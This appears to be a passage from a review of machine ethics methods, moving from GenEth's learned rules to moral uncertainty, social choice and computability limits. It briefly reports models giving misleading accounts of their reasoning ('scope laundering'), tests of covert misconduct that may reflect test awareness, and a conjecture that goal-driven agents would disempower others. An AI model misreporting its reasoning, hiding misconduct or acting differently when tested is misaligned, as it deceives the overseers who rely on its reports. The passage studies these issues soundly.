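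A second program, EthEl, used the same rule to decide when to remind a patient about a medicine and when to contact an overseer, such as a doctor. The doctor entered the greatest harm a missed dose could cause, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take to occur. EthEl adjusted the scores as the hours passed, so it might accept a patient's refusal at nine o'clock but contact the overseer at noon.

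*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma for which an ethicist can supply judged cases. In the care robot example, Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* scores each option on preventing harm and respecting autonomy, in that order. If missing the dose would hurt the man, notifying scores (1, −1) and not notifying scores (−1, 1). Notifying is better here, so the system subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and gets (2, −2). The table adds an invented case in which the pill is only a vitamin.

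| | Notify | Wait | Better action | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Notify | (2, −2) |
| Vitamin | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Wait | (0, 2) |

GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. Each judged case provides one of each, because swapping the two actions turns a correct preference into a mistaken one. The rule must therefore accept (2, −2) and (0, 2) and reject (−2, 2) and (0, −2). Write ΔH for the difference on harm and ΔA for the difference on autonomy. The system sets a minimum for each and raises the minimums until no mistaken preference gets through:

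1. Start with ΔH ≥ −2 and ΔA ≥ −2. This accepts all four examples.
2. Raise the minimum for harm to 1. This rejects both mistakes and still accepts the heart drug, but it also rejects the correct preference about the vitamin.
3. Add an alternative clause for the vitamin, with both minimums at −1. The mistake (−2, 2) fails on harm, (0, −2) fails on autonomy, and (0, 2) passes.

The resulting rule prefers one action to another if ΔH ≥ 1, or if ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔA ≥ −1. The rule that GenEth learned about medication with an ethicist's help has the same form, but also covers the benefit of the drug (ΔB). The robot should notify if at least one of these holds:

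- ΔH ≥ 1
- ΔB ≥ 3
- ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1

Under the learned rule, preventing one more degree of harm justifies a call however much the call reduces autonomy. This differs from the weighted sum that Dyoub and colleagues describe in their account of MedEthEx and EthEl. Anderson and Anderson say they had already proved that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact.

The judged cases in the table don't establish that. They show that a difference of 2 on harm justifies overriding the man and that a difference of 0 doesn't, so the minimum could be 1 or 2. The system picks 1 because it raises minimums only as far as the known mistakes require. This approach also makes the last clause of the published rule very loose. If notifying were one degree worse on harm, three degrees worse on benefit and one degree worse on autonomy, the clause would still favour notifying. Such a case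 may never arise, but an ethicist would have to think of it and enter it to correct the rule.

GenEth can detect some gaps by itself. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist judges them differently, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a missing feature, use a finer scale or change a verdict. People can also trace every verdict to a clause of the rule, and every clause to the cases behind it.

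To test the learned rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and there was no question on which most of them disagreed with it. However, 60% of the questions came from cases the system had learned from. Agreement on these is better evidence that the ethicists agree with one another than that the system learned anything. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%.

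Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. Rewording may help, but it would make the test less like the robot's job, in which nobody points out the features. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz later ran the method on a simulated robot and a real one (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018).

### Fixed principles and learned facts

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, who objected to taking moral principles from data, instead have people write the principles and use learning only to find out facts. They start with an "action plan", which pairs an action with the agent's reasons for it. They use logic to turn each plan into a test proposition that must be true for the plan to be ethical, then use machine learning or a survey to estimate whether it is true.

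One of their plans concerns an automated ambulance. Let C(a) mean that ambulance a would arrive sooner with its siren and lights on, and A(a) that it uses them. The plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where the arrow means that the agent takes C(a) to justify A(a). Their generalisation principle, a relative of Kant's universal law, gives this test proposition:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent a is really the designer of the software, who must be able to rationally believe that every ambulance could use its siren whenever this saves time, even with no emergency, and that the siren would still save time for this ambulance. If the evidence suggests that drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would probably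 pass this test, since that is roughly what ambulances do now and drivers still pull over.

This removes a weakness of the Kantian theorem provers. Olson's proof against false promises relied on an untrue premise about when people stop believing promises. Kim and colleagues would instead investigate the effect of widespread lying. But the evidence is hard to get because the question is about a hypothetical world. A system trained on today's traffic, for example, has data only on drivers who assume that a siren means an emergency.

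The test can also pass plans it shouldn't. Suppose the care robot's plan is to hide a refused pill in food whenever the patient wouldn't notice. If every carer did this, alert patients would probably start checking their food, so the plan fails the test for them. Patients with severe dementia might never notice, so the plan could pass for the people least able to protect themselves.

Kim and colleagues have a separate principle for such cases. An agent may not adopt a plan that it must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. They imagine someone who steps into the road to catch a bus and doesn't see a car coming. Pulling her back involves force but doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross only if no cars were approaching.

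Whether hiding the man's pill violates this principle depends on his plan. If he has decided to take no pills this morning, hiding one violates his autonomy. If he has decided to skip the pill because he mistakes his heart drug for a vitamin, his reason doesn't apply. On this definition, hiding the pill would then be no more a violation than pulling the pedestrian back, even though the robot could tell him what the pill is. A second principle, such as maximising utility, would have to rule out hiding it.

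The autonomy test also depends on what is possible rather than what is likely. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might still avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because it would certainly interfere with the pedestrian's plans. The test therefore requires the car to brake, however likely a fatal crash from behind is. Kim and colleagues did not build a system, and note that their proposal would require the part that makes ethical decisions to consist of rules.

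### Language models that write logic for a solver

Writing cases in logic by hand is slow. A language model can instead translate a case into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that applies the rules of logic exactly, can draw the conclusion. This should remove mistakes of inference, but the model can still mistranslate the case.

The best recent tests concern law and company policy rather than morality, but they involve similar rules about what people must and may do. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models passages from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether each passage supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither. They compared the models' direct answers with those of the solver Z3, which checks whether statements can all be true together. If the passage and the denial of the claim cannot both be true, the claim follows.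 They also had each model act as the solver and work out an answer from the formulas it had written.

| Model | Direct answer | Model works from its formulas | Z3 works from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

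The solver raised accuracy for one model and lowered it for the other four. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%, which is higher than two of the models scored with the solver.

Z3 doesn't make logical errors, so nearly all its wrong answers must come from the formulas it received, apart from any cases that people mislabelled. By this reasoning, bad translation led to wrong answers in about a quarter of the cases for Claude and more than half for DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Wang and colleagues also identify translation as the main bottleneck. Many of the formulas left out assumptions that a reader would make without noticing.

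One agreement allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This rules out using it for purposes outside the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and nothing in the passage shows that it does. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they changed 89 of the dataset's original labels from following or contradictory to neither. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a claim followed or needed a further assumption.

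The models' own reasoning from the formulas scores higher in the table but is less trustworthy. Claude scored higher than Z3 on the same formulas, so it must sometimes have reached correct answers that the formulas did not support. Wang and colleagues call one form of this "scope laundering", in which a model reports a result as if it came from the formal reasoning when the solver gives a different one. A care robot that did this could show the man a logical derivation that had nothing to do with its decision.

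*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. It compared models' direct answers with the results of programs they wrote in Prolog, a logic programming language, from the rules and facts of a case. On 80 hard questions about airline baggage fees, OpenAI's o3 got 37.8% right directly and 90.8% with programs, after seeing worked examples. All eight models tested did better with programs on these questions. But on 30 hard yes-or-no questions about tax, o3's score fell from 59.5 to 29.5 (out of 100, on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" equally), and six other models also did worse.

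The airline gain depends on worked examples as well as the solver. Without the examples, o3's programs got only 18.5% of the fees right, about half as many as o3 got right by answering directly. Many of the wrong programs also ran without an error message, so a user would have no warning that the answer was wrong. Fees suit this approach because the policy states every charge and limit, whereas moral rules are rarely spelled out that way.

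In the training experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a language model extracted moral dilemmas from texts and encoded the competing duties for the solver Z3. Researchers instructed the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, for instance by asserting X for one and "not X" for the other. Z3 can confirm that these two statements conflict, but that reveals little about the story, because the model was told to write them that way. Encoding the care robot's choice as "accept the refusal" against "don't accept it" would leave out the option of asking the man why he refuses.

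### Training on written principles

Developers can avoid translating principles into logic by training a language model to work from principles in ordinary language. In the method Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers using the principles, and use its choices to train a preference model. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer than the early lists of principles. It mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to have certain values, and it contains only a few absolute prohibitions.

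OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It trains a model on reasoning that cites the relevant parts of a safety policy, but leaves the policy out of the prompt so the model learns to recall it from memory. During reinforcement learning, another model that is given the policy scores the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

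A principle written in ordinary language can cover cases that a fixed list of features would miss. If the principle is that the robot should respect people's choices about their own bodies, a language model can apply it to pills, haircuts and blood tests without anybody defining a duty for each. It can also recognise that the man's choice may not count if he is delirious. Dyoub and colleagues thought experts could never write out such connections as rules.

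Outside tests of models trained this way have had mixed results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 on written principles against covert misconduct. The rate of such misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though they warned that this might be partly because the model was aware of being tested. Libert's and Reblitz-Richardson's results are less encouraging. Claude's choices still depended on wording, and reasoning could still make OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to obey a rule even when doing so harmed someone else.

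True premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid proof, but a written principle only makes some answers more likely than others, so the same principle and facts can produce different verdicts on two runs. Dennis and colleagues could check every state in their model of Ethan's emergency. A constitution gives developers more flexibility, but nobody can list all the situations it covers, so developers can't get the same guarantee.

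### Deciding what the words apply to

Before any of these systems can apply a rule, someone or something has to decide whether a situation involves "harm" or "consent". GenEth starts from scores such as (1, −1) rather than from raw observations, such as a man pushing a cup away. MedEthEx gets its scores by asking a health worker about the case. A robot would have to work them out from its sensors, a doctor's instructions or what the patient tells it. In the vitamin case, changing the harm score for waiting from 0 to −1 is enough to make the rule learned from the two cases rank each action above the other, so the robot can no longer use it to choose.

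Anderson and Anderson illustrate the problem, though they discuss it only briefly. They imagine a robot reminding a care home resident to take his medicine. He is talking to someone and says he will take it later, which the robot accepts. By the second reminder, a doctor has warned that he will soon be in pain without the drug. He does not respond, even after the robot explains this, so it tells a nurse that he has not agreed to take his medicine. Perhaps he was refusing, but he may not have heard. If so, a louder reminder would have prevented the pain without involving anyone else.

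More definitions help only up to a point. Suppose the designers define consent as agreement by someone who understands what he is agreeing to. The robot then has to decide whether the man understands, and a definition of understanding would contain more words for it to apply. Eventually the robot has to recognise an example without another rule, which learned systems are good at. But they can also learn their trainers' mistakes, such as treating every patient who doesn't object as willing.

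This makes it hard to limit learning to facts, which is what Kim and colleagues want to do. Whether the man nodded is a factual question. Calling the nod consent also implies that he has given the robot a reason to go ahead, and people who agree that he nodded may disagree about whether he gave that reason. If nurses supply the labels for "consent", the system learns some of their moral judgement as if it were fact.

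Designers can at least have the robot record how it interpreted the man's behaviour and which rule it applied, and have it pass doubtful cases to a nurse. When he asks why it called his doctor, it can tell him that it took his silence for a refusal, and he can explain that his hearing aid was off.

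## When no complete ranking exists or can be computed

Even if the robot hears every answer correctly and never mistakes silence for a refusal, it may be unable to rank its options. Some may have no correct ranking, and ranking others may take longer than anyone has. These limits affect both rule-based and learned systems, and most of them affect people too.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

A robot in a care home has a free hour. It can keep Ada company, because she is lonely, or help Bert practise walking after a fall. Suppose careful people who know them both judge that neither option is better. We might conclude that the options are equally good, but Joseph Raz and other philosophers have given an argument against this:

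1. Visiting Ada is neither better nor worse than walking with Bert.
2. Visiting Ada for an extra five minutes is slightly better than the original visit.
3. The longer visit is still not better than walking with Bert.
4. If the original options were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other.
5. So the original options are not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it is sound, any system that gives each option a single number will get this case wrong. If the visit and the walk have the same score, five extra minutes are enough to decide the case in Ada's favour, and if their scores differ, one ranks above the other.

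Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues instead that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and imagines a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi, who is clearly worse than Mozart. If we improve Talentlessi in small steps, he eventually matches Michelangelo. Chang thinks no single small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. But similar reasoning would show that a man can't go bald by losing one hair at a time, since no single loss seems to make him bald.

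John Broome's reply to the small-improvement argument is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the longer visit is better than the walk, so step 3 isn't true. A numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose company deserves somewhere between 40% and 60% of the weight, and recovery deserves the rest:

| | Company | Recovery | Score with 40% on company | Score with 60% on company |
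|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Longer visit | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Walk | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The longer visit beats the original one at every weight in the range, but whether either visit beats the walk depends on the weight. Someone who believes in vagueness will say that "better" has no precise weights, while someone who believes in incomparability will say that several weights are reasonable and none is uniquely correct. In both cases, the robot can use the same partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

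### Acting on a partial order

The robot can discard the shorter visit because the longer one is better at every weight. This leaves the longer visit and the walk. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) lists several ways a machine could handle unranked options, such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, or treating the options as equally good.

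Doing nothing would be the worst choice, since neither resident would get any help. Looking for another option is more promising, because Ada might enjoy joining Bert on his walk. Treating the options as equal is risky if the robot can switch between them. It might swap the longer visit for the walk, then the walk for the shorter visit, and end up with a worse option than it started with. It can prevent this by remembering which options it has already given up.

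A partial order is often enough to choose a permissible action. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates evaluating options from deciding which are permissible, and points out that the evaluation doesn't have to produce a single number. If both the visit and the walk are permissible, the robot does nothing wrong by choosing between them with a coin toss.

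Some systems rely on a complete ranking even though they appear not to. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, sorts values into ranked layers, and a higher layer always takes priority over a lower one. In one version, an action scores +1 for each value it promotes and −1 for each value it demotes, and the system adds up the scores within each layer. Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who will die unless he takes insulin from Carla, who is also diabetic. If both lives are in the top layer, taking the insulin and leaving it both score 0 there. The layer below contains property rights, so Hal should leave the insulin.

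The sums rank or tie every pair of actions, even though Badea says an advantage of the layers is that the values don't need a total order. Badea also allows finer scores. If we reduce the effect on Carla's life from 1 to 0.9, taking the insulin scores 0.1 and leaving it scores −0.1, so Hal should now take it. This small change settles a choice between two lives, as it would if the options had been exactly equal.

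### Uncertainty between moral theories

The robot's designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right. They could give each theory a credence, which is their probability that it is correct, and have each theory score every action. The expected moral value of an action a is then the sum of its scores, weighted by credence:

V(a) = c₁ × t₁(a) + c₂ × t₂(a) + …

Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory and 0.4 in a duty-based one. The man has refused his heart drug, and the robot can hide it in his porridge or accept his refusal.

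| | Utilitarian score | Duty score | Expected value | Expected value with duty scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the pill | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

Doubling the duty scores changes only their units, like measuring a road in half-miles instead of miles. The duty-based theory still ranks the actions in the same order, with the same relative gaps between them. But the robot now accepts the refusal instead of hiding the pill. Someone has to choose the units by deciding how much well-being is worth one deception, and neither theory provides a way to decide this.

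A theory with very large scores can also dominate the result. A third theory with a credence of only 1% would outweigh both of the others if it scored hiding the pill at −100,000. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes ways of combining theories that avoid this.

One response is to follow the most probable theory and ignore the rest. This makes the units irrelevant, but it also ignores how much is at stake. The choice also depends on how we count theories. If we split utilitarianism into two versions with credences of 0.3 each, the duty-based theory becomes the most probable one, although the designers are no more confident in it than before.

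Another response is to rescale every theory so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Hiding the pill then gets 0.6 and accepting the refusal gets 0.4, whatever units we started with. But suppose the robot could also cancel all the man's prescriptions, which scores −90 on the utilitarian theory and 5 on the duty-based one. Accepting the refusal now gets 0.9 on the rescaled utilitarian theory, because it is much better than cancelling the prescriptions. Its expected value rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, while hiding the pill stays at 0.6. The robot now accepts the refusal instead of hiding the pill, only because we added an option that both theories rank below accepting the refusal.

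Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. A theory doesn't get more delegates by assigning larger numbers to outcomes. If the utilitarians had 60 of 100 delegates, they would win every simple majority vote. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives minorities something to trade. The duty delegates might let the robot remind patients more often in return for a ban on hiding pills.

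Eckersley objects that a parliament still has a version of the exchange-rate problem. This objection seems too strong, since delegates only have to compare how much different decisions matter under their own theory. But what the delegates agree on depends on the voting rule and on which decisions they can trade, and the designers choose both.

### When the robot rejects what every theory prefers

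Credences could also depend on the situation. For example, a utilitarian calculation deserves less trust when the robot has had no time to work out the consequences. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, represent this by multiplying each credence by a reliability factor, which can differ between actions. They then rescale the credences for each action to add up to 1.

In their example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a supply of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The credence is 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. The two-level theory's rule about saving lives covers the patient but not the insulin. The robot's computer is weak, so scores that depend on calculation get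 a reliability factor of 0.1, while the score from the rule gets 1.

| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarian score | 4 | 3 |
| Credences × reliability | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.06 and 0.4 |
| Rescaled credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Expected value | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although saving the insulin scores higher on both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including expected moral value with this kind of adjustment, can violate it.

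They don't consider this a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. In their illustration, women had a higher admission rate than men in every department at Berkeley but a lower rate overall, because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it is a poor reason to accept the robot's choice. At Berkeley, the figures for each department are the fairer guide to how the university treated women. The equivalent figures here are the scores on each theory, and the insulin scores higher on both. Rescaling also hides the unreliability that the reliability factors were meant to represent. Both of the insulin's scores are unreliable, so their factors cancel out and the insulin keeps its original expected value of 2.2. Perhaps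 the robot should save the patient because its predictions about the blockade are so doubtful. But then it should revise the insulin's scores rather than give more weight to a different theory when it scores the patient.

### Combining people's judgements

Designers who cannot agree on a theory may ask the public instead, as researchers did with the Moral Machine data. This approach combines people's choices by turning many preferences into one decision. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish it from two other kinds of combination. A system combines values when it weighs one morally relevant feature against another, such as the man's health against his autonomy. It combines uncertain evaluations when it averages over possible facts or theories.

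One example is a social media system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a news article about chemical weapons. Removing it protects a naked child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If an option needs at least two features in its favour to be permissible, the system may leave the photo up but may not remove it. If one feature against an option is enough to forbid it, both options are impermissible. Asking the public to choose wouldn't avoid such decisions, because the designers would still have to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

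The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings is fully satisfactory. Suppose there are at least three options, at least two people, and a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking. The method cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
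- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

Majority voting on pairs of options can produce a cycle, so it doesn't always give a transitive ranking. Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids cycles, but a third option can then change the order of the other two. Eckersley notes that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems if they can compare how strongly people feel. That requires a common scale for different people, which again raises the problem of choosing units.

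Amartya Sen showed that respecting personal freedom can also conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose the robot has one spare sleeping pill, which Ada or Bert may take. Ada dislikes sleeping pills and would most like nobody to take it, but she would rather take it herself than let Bert have it. Bert would most like Ada to take it, but he would rather take it himself than waste it.

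If Ada and Bert each have the final say over their own pills, nobody taking it ranks above Ada taking it, and Bert taking it ranks above nobody taking it. But both prefer Ada taking it to Bert taking it, so the group ranking is a cycle. Sen's result shows that no general rule can always respect both personal decisions and unanimous preferences. In this case, the robot could reasonably ignore each person's wishes about what the other takes. Baum and Slavkovik similarly argue that if someone wants their phone to block nude images, what most other users find acceptable shouldn't override that.

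### Comparing populations of different sizes

Some conflicts remain even if we can measure everyone's well-being on the same scale. Eckersley discusses theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. He argues that these theorems matter for systems that allocate doctors' time or medical tests, because these decisions involve trade-offs between length of life, quality of life and fertility.

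One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from the condition that some equal population with very high well-being is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose it is a million people with a well-being of 100 each, and that a life at 3 is barely worth living. Arrhenius's other conditions then lead to a contradiction:

1. Raise the million people to 101 and add many more people at 1. This doesn't make things worse, since the original people are better off and the new lives are worth living.
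2. If we add enough people at 1, an equal population of the same total size at 2 is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
4. So the huge population at 3 is better than the original million at 100.

But the million people at 100 were supposed to be at least as good as any population at 3, so no complete, transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Learning the ranking from human choices doesn't help, as Eckersley points out, because a complete ranking still violates one of them.

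Eckersley proposes that a system should be uncertain about some of these comparisons. It must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle unranked, because if it left only one, the others would determine that one by transitivity.

The system could also assign a probability to each possible ranking. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or more. Eckersley suggests that the system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next highest by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

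This is a sensible way to act while philosophers disagree, but the theorem doesn't show that there is no correct ranking, because one of its conditions may be false. For example, some philosophers accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while there is so little agreement. He also conjectures, without proving it, that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others.

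### A verdict that no program can always reach

A robot may be unable to work out the right answer even when there is only one and it has all the information it needs. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a villainous engineer in custody who claims to have reformed and delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot has to check whether any input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track. The engineer should stay in custody if such an input exists and go free otherwise.

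No program can answer this correctly for every piece of software she might write, because of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called Checker could always determine this. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and runs Checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. Contrary then runs forever if Checker outputs yes and stops if it outputs no.

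Now we give Contrary its own code as input. If it stops, Checker's answer was yes, so it should run forever. If it runs forever, Checker's answer was no, so it should stop. Each case is a contradiction, so Checker cannot exist.

The engineer could write switch software that runs another program for as many steps as there are digits in the switch software's input, and misdirects the train only if that program stops within those steps. Some input is dangerous if and only if the other program eventually stops. A robot that could always judge her software correctly could do Checker's job, which is impossible. The switch software finishes quickly on every input, so a guarantee that it never gets stuck doesn't help the robot.

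This is a limit on predicting what software will do, and the moral question is easy once we know that. The limit applies to a procedure that must work for all software, so the robot could still check many ordinary programs. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof of correctness that a computer can verify. A robot that installed only software with such a proof would reject some harmless programs, but it wouldn't need to solve the halting problem. The innocent engineer would still need another protection, such as a maximum time the robot can hold her without evidence. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better, but a guard who followed a fixed procedure would face the same limit.

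### Too many plans to compare

Other problems have a procedure that always works but takes too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how the computation needed grows with the size of a moral problem. If the robot already knows the value of every action, it can find the best one by checking each, and twice as many actions take twice as long. But one action can change the effect of another. Giving Bert a painkiller before his exercises may help him, while giving it with another drug may harm him. To be sure of finding the best plan, the robot may have to check every combination of actions.

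There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose at least one of n actions. With 30 actions, this is 1,073,741,823 plans, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about a second for 30 actions, but more than 37,000 years for 70. If the order of the actions also matters, four actions give 64 plans instead of 15, and 20 actions would take the same computer about 210 years. These times assume that the robot already knows how every plan would turn out, and predicting the outcomes takes further work.

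Rules can be quicker to apply. Szabo and Modgil mention a simple logic of defeasible rules whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. But Stenseke finds that more expressive rules, and rules that depend on what other agents will do, can also become intractable.

Learning has its own costs. Stenseke gives a formula for how many random examples a learner needs to get a yes-or-no rule approximately right:

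n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and H is the number of rules the learner considers. The formula assumes that one of these rules is correct and that the learner can find a rule that fits all the examples. Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no features, and we want at most 10% errors with 95% confidence. If the learner considers only rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent, about 250 examples are enough. If it considers every possible rule, the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, which is several times the number of possible cases. The two figures differ only because the learner makes different assumptions about morality before it sees any examples.

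Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is convincing if a perfect machine must always find the best plan, however large the problem. But the calculations are for the worst case, and many real problems are small or have a structure that makes them easier. A robot may also only need a plan that is good enough. Stenseke replies that someone then has to decide how far from the best plan is acceptable, and that even finding an approximate answer is sometimes intractable.

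People manage under the same constraints. A nurse with 30 tasks sees to anyone in danger first, then does the rest in an order that has worked before, without comparing every possible schedule. If a patient falls, she changes the order. She may never find the best schedule, but she can still tell that helping a patient in severe pain should come before arranging flowers.
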